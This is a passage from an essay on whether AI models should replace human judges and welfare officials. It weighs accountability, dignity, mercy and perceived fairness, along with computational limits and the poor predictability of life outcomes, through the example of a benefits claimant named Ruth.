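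Some decisions have no later outcome that a model could be trained to predict. Suppose an official must decide whether Ruth's circumstances are special enough to cancel a debt. How Ruth fares afterwards won't show whether the official was right, because the question was whether it was fair to make her pay. The office could train a model on past waiver decisions, and Goldberg's result suggests that such a model might be more consistent than the officials it copied. But Goldberg could check his equations against the patients' diagnoses, whereas the office could check its model only against more human decisions, which may be unfair in the same way.

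### Judging machines by their opinions

Extending the thesis to such decisions requires a different measure of quality. The American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed one in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). Judges explain their decisions in written opinions, which lawyers assess by how persuasive they are. Volokh therefore imagined opinion-writing competitions between human judges and software. If the software regularly won, and its operators could protect it from hacking and similar attacks, he thought people should in principle accept it as a judge. It would not matter whether anything like human judgement lay behind the opinions, since nobody can inspect what goes on in a human judge's head either.

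Volokh's test can account for more than a single outcome such as reoffending, because evaluators can mark an opinion down for ignoring a relevant principle or treating a claimant unfairly. But the test measures whether a text persuades its readers, and a skilled advocate can persuade people of a wrong result. If evaluators see only the facts that an opinion mentions, they may be convinced by one that leaves out Ruth's letter. The organisers could reduce that problem by giving evaluators the whole file and the losing side's best argument. They would still be relying on people to recognise a good judgment, so human judgement would remain the standard even if no human decided the case.

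In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber argues for machine judges on quite different grounds. The argument is aimed at textualists, who hold that judges should apply the ordinary meaning of a statute's words rather than look for what legislators had in mind. Kieffaber asks them to imagine a new country in 2030 where elected representatives write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. A citizen can ask the model whether a planned action is legal, and it will give the same answer if she goes ahead and ends up in court. Kieffaber assumes that the system works perfectly and asks whether such a country would be a utopia or a dystopia.

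Kieffaber thinks an honest textualist has to call rule by Judge.AI a utopia. Textualists give many reasons for their method, including democracy and legitimacy, but Kieffaber thinks these all come down to predictability, meaning that people should be able to know the law before they act. No human court can be as predictable as Judge.AI. Kieffaber thinks American rules such as the separation of powers and the ban on federal courts giving advisory opinions are no obstacle, because they exist to make up for human weaknesses that the machine does not have. A textualist who still objects must be relying on a view about what is morally good, which textualists say judges should not consider. "You're a moralist, or you're a formalist", Kieffaber writes, and denies that there is anything in between.

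Someone like Ruth would benefit from being able to ask in advance. She could have described her situation before she filled in the form and found out whether she was allowed to leave the old address on it. At present she would have to find a lawyer or take the risk. An office could offer such binding advice without replacing its judges, though human officials would struggle to answer everyone quickly and consistently.

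But textualists must want more than predictability. A law under which claimants with odd-numbered files always lose would be perfectly predictable, and so would a machine that misread every statute in the same way. Textualists want to predict what courts will do from the words the legislature enacted, so they also care whether the machine reads those words correctly. Kieffaber's example assumes that it does, but an actual language model may give different answers when someone describes the same facts in different words.

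The choice between moralist and formalist also stops making sense when the text itself requires a moral judgement. If a statute excuses a claimant who had a "reasonable excuse", a judge who considers whether Ruth's fear was reasonable is following the text. Judge.AI would also have to apply some standard for what people may reasonably do to protect themselves. Citizens could predict its decisions only once that standard was set, and somebody would have to decide whether it was a good one.

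## The case for a human decision-maker even when the model is more accurate

Suppose the redundancy thesis is right about accuracy. Ruth's office has widened its model's target, set the thresholds carefully and tested the result, and the model now makes fewer wrong decisions than the caseworkers. Some philosophers and many judges would still want a person to decide whether Ruth must repay, because they think how an official reaches a decision matters as well as the decision itself.

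Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, defends this view against Volokh's maxim that "what matters is the result, not the process". Someone choosing a life partner has reason to choose well, but also to make the choice herself, even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. Tasioulas begins with a passage in which Plato compares a doctor who rushes from slave to slave, prescribing without explanation, with one who treats free people, questions them, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until they agree. Plato's speakers prefer the second doctor, but the comparison doesn't separate the value of the process from the value of the result, because that doctor also learns more from his patients and so probably cures more of them.

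Tasioulas names explainability, answerability and reciprocity as values in how decisions are made, but he does not think they alone settle whether machines should replace judges. The American law professor Aziz Huq is more sceptical. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines the possible grounds for such a right and finds that none supports it in general.

Several senior judges defended human judging in 2026. Lord Sumption, formerly of the UK Supreme Court, called judging "an inherently human business", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. N. V. Anjaria of India's Supreme Court said that AI can be part of the justice system but "cannot be the decision-maker", according to IANS's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026). The former Australian chief justice Robert French described the "inescapably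 human dimension" of resolving disputes in a paper that the president of Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal cited in a speech. The scholar Gabrielle Appleby, who has studied judges since 2012, titled an October article *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Stern (2024), in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, had found a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decision-making, at least for now.

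These statements show that the view is common among judges, but judges have a stake in whether they are replaced, so the arguments for the view have to be assessed on their merits. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein observe, in a passage Tasioulas quotes, that people in authority dislike losing their discretion and may feel like "cogs in a machine".

### Someone to answer for the decision

When Ruth gets a letter telling her to repay £2,000, she may want, besides a list of reasons, to ask whoever made the decision how they could think it fair, and to hear them defend it or apologise. If the decision was careless, she may want somebody to blame. A language model can write a defence or an apology, but it has no job to lose. If nobody in the office made the decision, the staff and the software supplier can each refer Ruth to the other.

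But the person who answers for a decision need not be the one who made it. Ministers answer for their departments, and the director of Ruth's office could answer for its model. Huq argues that a model's decisions also have reasons behind them, because people build reasons into the model when they choose its data and its target. In Ruth's case, the developers supplied those reasons long before she applied. Huq adds that public bodies often give no reasons at all, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal.

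The director's answer would still be incomplete, because she could defend the model in general without knowing why the refuge's letter had so little effect on Ruth's result. For an answer about her own case, Ruth needs somebody who has studied it and could have decided differently.

A human signature on a decision does not guarantee that the signer can answer for it. Australian Public Law's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which would cut the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review every draft and either sign it or revise it, and the department would investigate any revision made because the referee disagreed. A claimant could name the person who signed, but a referee with a few minutes per case could hardly defend the ruling as their own, and the prospect of an investigation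 would give them a reason to avoid disagreeing. Answerability is a good argument for giving someone the time and power to change Ruth's result, but it doesn't require that person to decide every claim first.

### Being judged by someone who could be in your place

The caseworker who judges Ruth lives under the same benefit rules. She could lose her job, apply for help and have a stranger decide whether her own fear was reasonable. Being judged by such a person expresses a kind of equality, since any rule she applies to Ruth could also apply to the caseworker herself. Juries are the best-known institution that works this way.

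Tasioulas connects the rule of law with what he calls rational autonomy, a person's capacity to step back from her desires, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on her own judgement. He asks whether a decision-maker must have this capacity in order to respect it fully in others. He thinks AI systems lack it because they pursue goals that somebody else has set.

Judges tend to make this case by pointing to AI's lack of feeling. Sumption says that AI lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings". In *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*, Neilson (2026) reports that another Australian chief justice, Peter Quinlan, worries that the absence of qualia, the felt quality of conscious experience, could make law "inhuman".

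If empathy helps officials understand Ruth, it should make their decisions more accurate, but we are assuming the model is more accurate still. So empathy can be a reason for a human to decide only if it has value apart from its effect on the result. Many officials could also end up in Ruth's place only in theory. A judge with a secure salary and his own house, for example, is unlikely ever to sleep in a refuge.

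That leaves equality under the rules. An office could partly secure this without a human decision-maker, because the legislators and managers who choose the model's target can be subject to its decisions too. This reply is fair when the question is whether someone's shelter costs are correct, but it is less convincing in a criminal court, where the judge condemns a person on behalf of the community. It is hard to see how a model, which is outside the community, could do that.

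### Dignity

The argument from dignity usually starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. Teo (2025), in *The Unbearable Likeness of Being*, argues that AI systems do this structurally. They group people by their likeness to others and use them for ends those people did not choose. They also optimise, reducing values that share no common scale to something a computer can maximise. Teo uses the philosopher Carol Gould's view that people exercise their freedom through social relationships to argue that such systems cut individuals off from that context. Ruth's record, for example, contains her three addresses but not the relationships that explain them.

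Human officials can also treat people as means. If Ruth's caseworker has to recover a certain sum each month, Ruth is a source of money to the caseworker. Huq cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane, because the law treated people as objects. A human would have given the order, but what the state proposed to do was still an affront to dignity.

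Huq also thinks that a human decision can be less dignified than a machine's. A claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who takes a dislike to her. Huq mentions people who find a therapy chatbot easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged", and suggests that welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might also prefer a machine. Ruth might rather type that she fled a violent man than say it across a counter, or she might be insulted that no human read it. Since either reaction would be reasonable, dignity is a better reason to give her a choice than to require a human decision for everyone.

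### Mercy

Suppose Ruth also failed to report two weeks' wages because she needed the money for a deposit on a flat. She knew the rule, the rule is fair, and she owes £400. An official might still let her off because she has had enough to bear. Unlike Aristotle's equity, which corrects a rule when it gives the wrong result, mercy spares someone the right result. An official could therefore have reason to show mercy even if a model never made a mistake.

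Huq replies that mercy is a poor foundation for a right because it is discretionary. But someone with no right to mercy can still have a right to ask for it. A prisoner who isn't entitled to a pardon would still lose something if there were no longer anyone who could grant one.

Tasioulas points out that legal rules can include mercy. For example, sentencing guidelines may treat an offender's repentance as a ground for leniency. Software could apply a rule like that. Only leniency that goes beyond the rules needs someone with the authority to grant it, and a legislature could in principle give a model that authority. A defender of human mercy who objects to this has to argue that forgiveness means something only when it comes from a person. That is plausible for granting a pardon but less plausible for forgiving £400.

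Judges who are free to show mercy can also use that freedom to be harsh. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, which had worked as a simple formula, were no longer binding. According to Huq, differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. One study estimated that a defendant assigned a harsh judge could serve six months longer. Some of the lighter sentences may have been merciful, but whether a defendant got one depended partly on which judge heard the case.

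### Posner's coin

In an April 2026 lecture, the American law professor Eric Posner gave a different reason for keeping human judges. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

Such cases can arise even when nobody disputes the facts. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr call one kind "imprecision", where settled facts do not determine which side of the legal line a case falls on. If the law favours neither side, neither result is more accurate, so using a human judge does not reduce accuracy.

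Something similar is true of predictions close to a threshold. With threshold t, choosing the dearer option instead of the cheaper one adds an expected cost of

|p − t| × (C_FP + C_FN).

The office's original costs add up to £1,500 and its threshold is 0.2, so the wrong choice costs an extra £150 on average at a score of 0.3, but only £15 at 0.21. If the scores are calibrated, the office could give caseworkers every claim scored between 0.19 and 0.21 and lose at most £15 a claim on average, plus the caseworkers' wages, even if they always chose the more expensive option.

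It is less clear what the human contributes. A coin toss leaves nothing to argue about, so Posner presumably wants someone to take responsibility for the choice and give reasons that others can attack. A language model can write reasons too. Posner doubts that those reasons produced its decision, but he also thinks that judges' public justifications differ from how they really decide, so this doubt does not distinguish a model from a judge very well.

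A better argument is that a single model would probably decide similar close cases the same way. A question the law had left open would then have a fixed answer that no legislature had chosen. Human judges would decide such cases both ways, and an appeal court could compare their arguments before settling the point. But until it did, two people in the same position might get different results. Tasioulas doubts that this breaches the rule of law when both results are legally permissible, though he accepts that people disagree about whether it is unfair.

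### What people perceive as fair

Sumption also predicts that people will accept adverse decisions less readily from a machine than from a human. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) tested something close to this in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read about three public decisions: where police should search people for weapons, whom a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. They randomly varied who made the decisions and asked participants to rate the procedure's fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

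| Who decides | Fairness | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human, who always makes their own analysis as well as seeing the algorithm's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human, who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm, with no possibility of override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The fully automated procedure came last, but it scored above the midpoint of the scale and only a quarter of a point behind the human alone. That difference was real but very small, with an effect size, r, of 0.068, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum. The largest gap, between the fully automated procedure and a human who also made a full analysis, had an r of 0.155.

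Expected accuracy explained much of the advantage of combining human and algorithm, but the dislike of full automation was about as strong after the researchers controlled for expected accuracy. So participants seem to object to something besides mistakes. *'It's reducing a human being to a percentage'* (Binns et al., 2018) reports three earlier experiments in which people's concerns about algorithmic decisions included arbitrariness and indignity.

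Other studies found that people sometimes favour algorithms. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a survey in which students considered university admissions by algorithm fairer than admissions by a committee, and a study in which participants judged automated decisions fairer when the consequences were severe. In another experiment, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few of the local police were Black. Public employees preferred human decisions for complex tasks and algorithms for simple ones.

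These ratings don't show which procedure is fair. Participants rated a human who usually relies on the algorithm about as highly as a human who does all the work, so an office could gain most of the approval by adding an official who rarely reads the files. Participants also thought the human and the algorithm were about equally accurate, although algorithms usually predict better. They were responding to short descriptions rather than to decisions about their own benefits. Preferences may also change as people get used to automation, as Cary Coglianese suggests in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*.

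Perceived fairness still deserves some weight, because people who distrust an office may not apply for help or tell it the truth. But officials can often address this distrust by giving individualised reasons, as in the German experiment by Henning and Langenbach.

### The price in wrong decisions

Langford (2020) argues that critics of automated public decisions should acknowledge the trade-off between human and machine failure. Suppose caseworkers decide 10 per cent of claims wrongly and the model 8 per cent. In an office with 10,000 claims, keeping the caseworkers means 200 more wrong decisions, or one for every 50 people. The question is then whether giving 50 people a human decision is worth one more wrong result among them.

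In general, let e_h and e_m be the error rates of the human and the model, L the average harm of a wrong decision, and c the extra cost of staff. A human decision is worth having if its value to the claimant, apart from accuracy, is at least

(e_h − e_m) × L + c.

If L is £1,000 and c is £40, the figure is 0.02 × £1,000 + £40, or £60. Some claimants might think that a reasonable price for a person who listened and could answer for the result, but few would pay it for someone who only signed the decision.

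High stakes, often given as a reason for humans to decide, strengthen the case for a human only if they raise the value of having one by more than they raise L. That may happen in a criminal trial, where reciprocity and mercy matter most. But even in criminal cases, L can be too large. If the New York bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues is right, as many as 42 of every 100 people the judges jailed could have been released without any increase in crime. It would be hard to justify their detention to them on the ground that a fellow citizen made the decision.

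The people who want a human decision may not be the ones harmed by its errors. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes in 2018. Under pressure from the community, officials went back to choosing where to look themselves, and they found far fewer defective pipes. This harmed the residents whose defective pipes stayed in the ground, whether or not they had objected to the model.

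### Deciding first or hearing the appeal

Having humans hear appeals, rather than decide every case, might provide much of the same value with fewer drawbacks. Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) proposes a qualified human right to a human decision, which would ban automating some decisions and let people opt out of or appeal others. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest automated decisions, modelled on due process. According to *The right to human decision*, many governments, including those of China, Canada and the United States, have endorsed some form of human review in their AI guidelines.

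Appeals suit mercy especially well, because an official can't show mercy until someone has established what the rule requires. They can also meet the demand for answerability if the official decides the case afresh instead of checking that the software ran properly. Claimants who don't appeal would have only the director to question, but they could have had an official to question as well if they had appealed.

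Reciprocity is harder to satisfy. If it requires a fellow citizen to consider Ruth's case before the state does anything serious to her, a hearing six months after her payments stop comes too late. An appeal would be soon enough if the office had to wait for it before stopping the payments. For a criminal conviction, even that would not be enough, because on this view the condemnation itself should come from a person.

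Whether the option of appealing to a human protects people's dignity depends on what they object to. If someone finds it degrading to be judged by a machine at all, the appeal comes after the harm is done. But someone who dreads explaining herself to a stranger is better off if a machine decides first and a human gets involved only at her request.

Huq has a practical objection to appeals. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into the result and found the mistake. But if everyone could appeal, Huq argues, undeserving applicants would do so as well as honest ones like Taylor, and officials could not always tell them apart. Wealthier and better-informed people might also appeal more often.

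Suppose the office's model refuses 2,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly. If 120 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and officials uphold 70 per cent of their appeals, that corrects 84 errors. If 340 of the rightly refused claimants also appeal and officials uphold 20 per cent of their appeals, that creates 68 new errors. The net gain is only 16 correct decisions, and there would be no gain if officials upheld 25 per cent of the appeals from rightly refused claimants. But wrongly refusing someone rent money is usually worse than wrongly paying it, so the appeals could be worthwhile even then. Officials would also decide only 460 cases, rather than every claim.

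Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" and have officials audit the whole system instead of reviewing individual results. Audits would help future claimants more than one successful appeal does, and an office can do both. But an audit cannot excuse Ruth from paying the £400. If an audit shows that the model treats people in refuges badly, somebody still has to reopen her case.

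## Whether limits on computation and prediction favour human judges

A defender of human judges can dispute the claim that the model is more accurate. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can answer certain questions, and social scientists have found that even very large datasets yield poor predictions about people's lives. Either finding supports keeping human judges only if people are free of the same limit, or less affected by it.

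### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell which will happen in every case. The usual version of the proof has three steps:

1. Suppose there were such a program, H. Given the text of any program and an input, H always outputs the right answer, either "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. D takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
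3. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of what a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a city wants a checker that can tell whether any given program will ever stop an honest claimant's payments. For any program P, someone could write a new program that first runs P and then stops everybody's payments. The new program stops payments exactly when P halts. A checker that worked on every program would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

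Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2021 to argue that no algorithm can determine, for every intelligent machine, whether it will harm people. Fox (2024) replies in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem concerns only a program's output, however long the program takes, whereas morality also depends on timing. A driverless bus full of schoolchildren may have less than a second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car. A program that nearly always reached the right answer too late would not be moral. If Fox is right, Rice's theorem does not settle whether an algorithm could identify every moral machine, though nobody has shown that one could.

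More important for a benefits office, the theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. As Fox points out, it does not rule out checking a particular program. Ruth's office has one program, and if its model uses twenty yes-or-no features, the office could run it on each of the roughly one million possible records and read the results. Someone would have to decide which results were wrong, but that difficulty is moral and has nothing to do with halting. If the office uses a language model, it cannot test every letter a claimant might write, but it can still run the model on Ruth's letter and see the recommendation.

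People have no general method either. If an auditor had a reliable step-by-step procedure for sorting all programs into harmful and harmless, a programmer could turn it into code, and Rice's theorem shows that no such code is possible. Fox defends the view that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can compute anything that any physical system can. If that is true and brains are physical, an auditor who relied on insight instead of a procedure would face the same limit.

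The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds escape such limits. He relied on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which applies to any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic and that a computer could list. The theorem shows how to construct an arithmetical statement that is true but that the axioms cannot prove. Lucas thought a mathematician could see that the statement was true, while a machine confined to those axioms could not prove it. The usual reply is that the statement is true only if the axioms are consistent, and mathematicians often cannot be certain of that. A machine can also prove that *if* the axioms are consistent, the statement is true. Even if Lucas were right about arithmetic, his argument would not show that humans are better at judging whether Ruth had a reasonable excuse.

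### A hardship fund with three requests

An algorithm that can solve a problem may still take far too long to do so. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how quickly the amount of computation grows as moral problems get larger. Stenseke begins with the example of a salad bar, where ingredients that taste good separately may taste awful together, so finding the best salad means considering combinations.

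A hardship fund can present the same kind of problem. Suppose the office handling Ruth's request has £900 left and three requests. Ruth needs £500 for a deposit, her sister £400 for rent arrears, and a pensioner £450 for a boiler. The office scores each payment by the good it would do. Ruth could sleep at her sister's if her sister keeps her flat, so paying both of them does less good than the sum of their separate scores.

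| Requests paid | Cost | Good done | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | £500 | 6 | Yes |
| Sister | £400 | 5 | Yes |
| Pensioner | £450 | 4 | Yes |
| Ruth and sister | £900 | 7 | Yes |
| Ruth and pensioner | £950 | 10 | No |
| Sister and pensioner | £850 | 9 | Yes |
| All three | £1,350 | 11 | No |

A caseworker in a hurry might pay the request with the highest score, then the next highest that fits the budget. This would select Ruth and her sister, for a total of 7. The best affordable choice is the sister and the pensioner, for a total of 9, but the caseworker has to compare combinations to find it.

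A set of n requests has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Three requests give 7, but thirty give 1,073,741,823, and a person who considered one per second would need about 34 years. A computer that checked a billion per second would finish in about a second, but with sixty requests it would need about 37 years, and every ten further requests would multiply the time by roughly a thousand.

Stenseke classifies the salad problem as NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a large class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe no method can solve all NP problems quickly. Stenseke finds similar obstacles in moral theories based on consequences, on rules and on virtues, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

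Perfect caseworkers are impossible for the same reason. Stenseke applies the analysis to minds as well as machines, and both have to settle for a choice that is good enough. With thirty requests, the computer clearly has the advantage once somebody has given it the scores. The hard part for the office was deciding that a deposit was worth 6 and a boiler 4, and results about complexity don't show who should decide that. A single claim like Ruth's also doesn't usually require a search through a billion combinations.

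### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem also seems to threaten machine learning directly. David Wolpert published its best-known form for learning in 1996. Under the theorem, all learning methods are equally accurate on cases they have not seen when their accuracy is averaged over every possible target function (the true rule connecting records with outcomes).

Suppose an office wants to predict whether claimants received too much, and records only whether a claimant has moved and whether she has missed an interview. This gives four kinds of record. If everyone with the same record has the same outcome, there are 2⁴, or 16, possible target functions. Once the office has seen three kinds of record, exactly two of the functions fit, and they differ only in whether claimants of the fourth kind received too much. Any prediction about the fourth kind is right for one function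 and wrong for the other. Averaged over all 16, every method is therefore right half the time, including one that predicts the opposite of whatever experience suggests.

The theorem's average counts every target function equally, including those where past cases are no guide to new ones. In real problems, past cases can be a guide. Claimants with similar records often have similar outcomes, and a method that assumes this will usually beat one that assumes the opposite. If benefit claims met the theorem's condition, a caseworker's twenty years of experience would not help her judge new claims either, because she also has to generalise from old cases.

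The theorem does support the more modest conclusion that no learning method is best for every problem. A supplier's success in predicting mortgage defaults is therefore weak evidence that its method will work for benefit claims. Hildebrandt's demand that people argue over a model's assumptions fits the theorem well.

### Why lives are hard to predict

Evidence about real people gives more reason for doubt than the theorems do. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. It used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age 9, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half the families. The researchers had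 to predict those outcomes for the other half, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job.

The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of predicting the average for everyone).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well. The teams used many methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

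A model with an R² of 0.05 gives decision-makers little useful information. Suppose 10 per cent of families face eviction and the model's probabilities are calibrated. The variance of its scores is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.0045, so a typical score lies about 7 percentage points from the 10 per cent average. The model could still help a council choose whom to phone with an offer of advice, but it would hardly ever give the council enough confidence to do something drastic.

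Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for the reasons by interviewing 40 families from the study. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far from the best model's prediction. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error arises because people with identical records have different outcomes. Learning error arises because the model has not correctly learned the average outcome for people with a given record.

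Bella had a happy early childhood. After researchers collected the last data used for the predictions, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of high school. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but got 1.75, because that term he was attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. Other relevant facts existed when the data were collected but were missing or poorly measured. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning. Hennessey said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant option, but their relationship was much worse than that.

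Adding a question about neighbours might reduce the irreducible error, but each new variable also gives the model more to learn, so the learning error can grow unless the data include many more families.

The six outcomes in the Challenge were not unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a single-variable model was only 0.01. A teenager's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53) were among the outcomes that were much easier to predict. But Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods on a sample of 2,121 families, so newer methods or larger datasets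 might do better.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used official records covering about six million residents, and others used a survey with only 1,382 known outcomes. The best model using official records identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of those it predicted would have a child did. A language model trained further on people's life histories did slightly worse than an older method. Adding records beyond about 100,000 people made little difference.

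The best survey model identified 66 per cent of the people who had a child, but 91 per cent of its positive predictions were right. It scored 0.76 on F1, which combines these two measures and has a maximum of 1. Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. They estimated that even someone who knew everyone's age, partnership and intentions would score only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey. The best model scored well below that range, so this kind of chance explains only part of its error.

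A model that used only people's stated intentions to have children scored 0.64. When the researchers removed those answers from two of the survey models, performance fell substantially, and the other variables could not make up for the loss. An office that wants to know what someone will do may therefore learn more by asking them, whether through a caseworker or a form, than by buying another database.

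### Whether experts do better

Teachers and social workers did not forecast outcomes for the same people in these competitions, so the results don't directly compare experts with models. In the Fragile Families Challenge an expert chose the four variables for the simple model, but a regression made the predictions. The long record of studies comparing clinical and statistical prediction gives little reason to expect that experts would have done better.

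Irreducible error limits people's predictions as well. A social worker who met Bella at nine could not have known that her father would die. Lundberg and colleagues state that their framework covers any prediction, whether a person or an algorithm makes it. An expert who knew which few variables matter might reduce the learning error, but the researchers see no evidence that anyone knows this about the course of a life.

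A social worker who stayed in touch with the family would have an advantage because she would hear of the death when it happened. Her advantage would come from newer information rather than better forecasting, and a model could use the news too if somebody recorded it. Charles's mother acted without needing a forecast. When she saw his grades fall, she told him "no more downstairs", and his grades recovered. When an outcome depends on events that nobody can foresee, checking on people and changing course often makes more sense than looking for a better forecaster.

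### Deciding without a prediction

When no model can predict an outcome, a person who decides by predicting it faces the same uncertainty and may handle it worse. The lack of a reliable model is therefore not enough reason to give the decision to a person. But it can be a reason not to base the decision on a prediction, whether a person or a model makes it.

The computer scientist Narayanan (2025) discusses this possibility for pretrial detention in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*. Like Dworkin, critics of this kind of "precrime" object to it no matter how accurate the predictions are. Their own reason is that it fails to respect people as responsible agents. Narayanan considers this debate worth having and does not take a side.

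Another objection does depend on accuracy. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing risk tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Kleinberg and colleagues may be right that an algorithm chooses better than New York's judges whom to jail. If Stevenson and Mayson are also right, neither the algorithm nor the judges can predict crime well enough to justify jailing most of the people they would choose. The same objection applies to any judge who relies on her own sense that a defendant is dangerous.

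Prediction can also be the wrong basis for offering help. In one of Narayanan's examples, two students are equally likely to drop out of college, one because he is struggling with the work and the other because he plans to start a company with investors' money. Academic counselling would help the first much more. The college needs to know how much difference its help would make to each student, which even a perfect forecast of who will drop out would not show. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) examines this gap between predicting an outcome and improving it.

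An agency could sometimes spend the money for a statistical model on helping more people instead. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, widening access does more good than improving targeting. Suppose a council has £100,000 for £500 grants to prevent evictions. If it spends £30,000 on a model, it can make 140 grants, and if 60 per cent of them work, it prevents 84 evictions. If it uses a simple rule instead, it can make 200 grants, and even if only 45 per cent work, it prevents 90. The model would prevent more evictions if it were cheap enough or the simple rule were inaccurate enough, so the council needs to compare these totals before buying a model.

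Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that any system that decides about people by predicting their future should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids a set of recurring flaws. This seems reasonable for detention, but applying it only to software would be odd. If a council withdrew its model and told caseworkers to estimate the same risk by instinct, its decisions would still depend on predictions, but there would be no developer to justify them.

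Some institutions cannot do without forecasts. A doctor has to consider what will happen if a patient goes home. A court that stopped estimating risk would need another basis for deciding whom to release before trial. It could release everyone except people facing the most serious charges, but whoever wrote that rule would probably have chosen those charges partly because they seemed to indicate danger. The rule would still rely on a crude prediction, although it would be public and would treat people with the same charge alike.

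Sentencing leaves more room for considerations other than risk. Youth tends to raise a defendant's risk of reoffending, but many people think it also makes the defendant less blameworthy. Narayanan reports that judges who override risk scores often do so partly because they consider young defendants less culpable. A judge who gives a nineteen-year-old a shorter sentence for that reason may fully accept the risk score, because she is deciding what the defendant deserves, which the score does not measure.

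Ruth's office is in an easier position than a court, because whether it overpaid her last spring is already a fact. Her score of 0.3 is an estimate, and the office can find out whether it did by checking her rent, her income and the dates of her move. It could use the score to choose which claims to check first, as long as it checks them safely, and stop anyone's payments only after finding that it overpaid them. That would protect Ruth from losing money because of what other claimants did, whether a caseworker or a computer did the checking.

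## Whether models can learn the considerations that rules leave out

Suppose Ruth's office checks the facts and finds that it did overpay her because she left her old address on her claim. It must then decide whether she had a reasonable excuse, which checking more dates and rents won't settle. Nobody can list every reasonable excuse in advance, but people learn to recognise them from examples, and a model might too. Researchers have tested this by training models on ordinary people's moral opinions and, more recently, by giving language models the same cases as human judges.

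### Delphi and the majority vote

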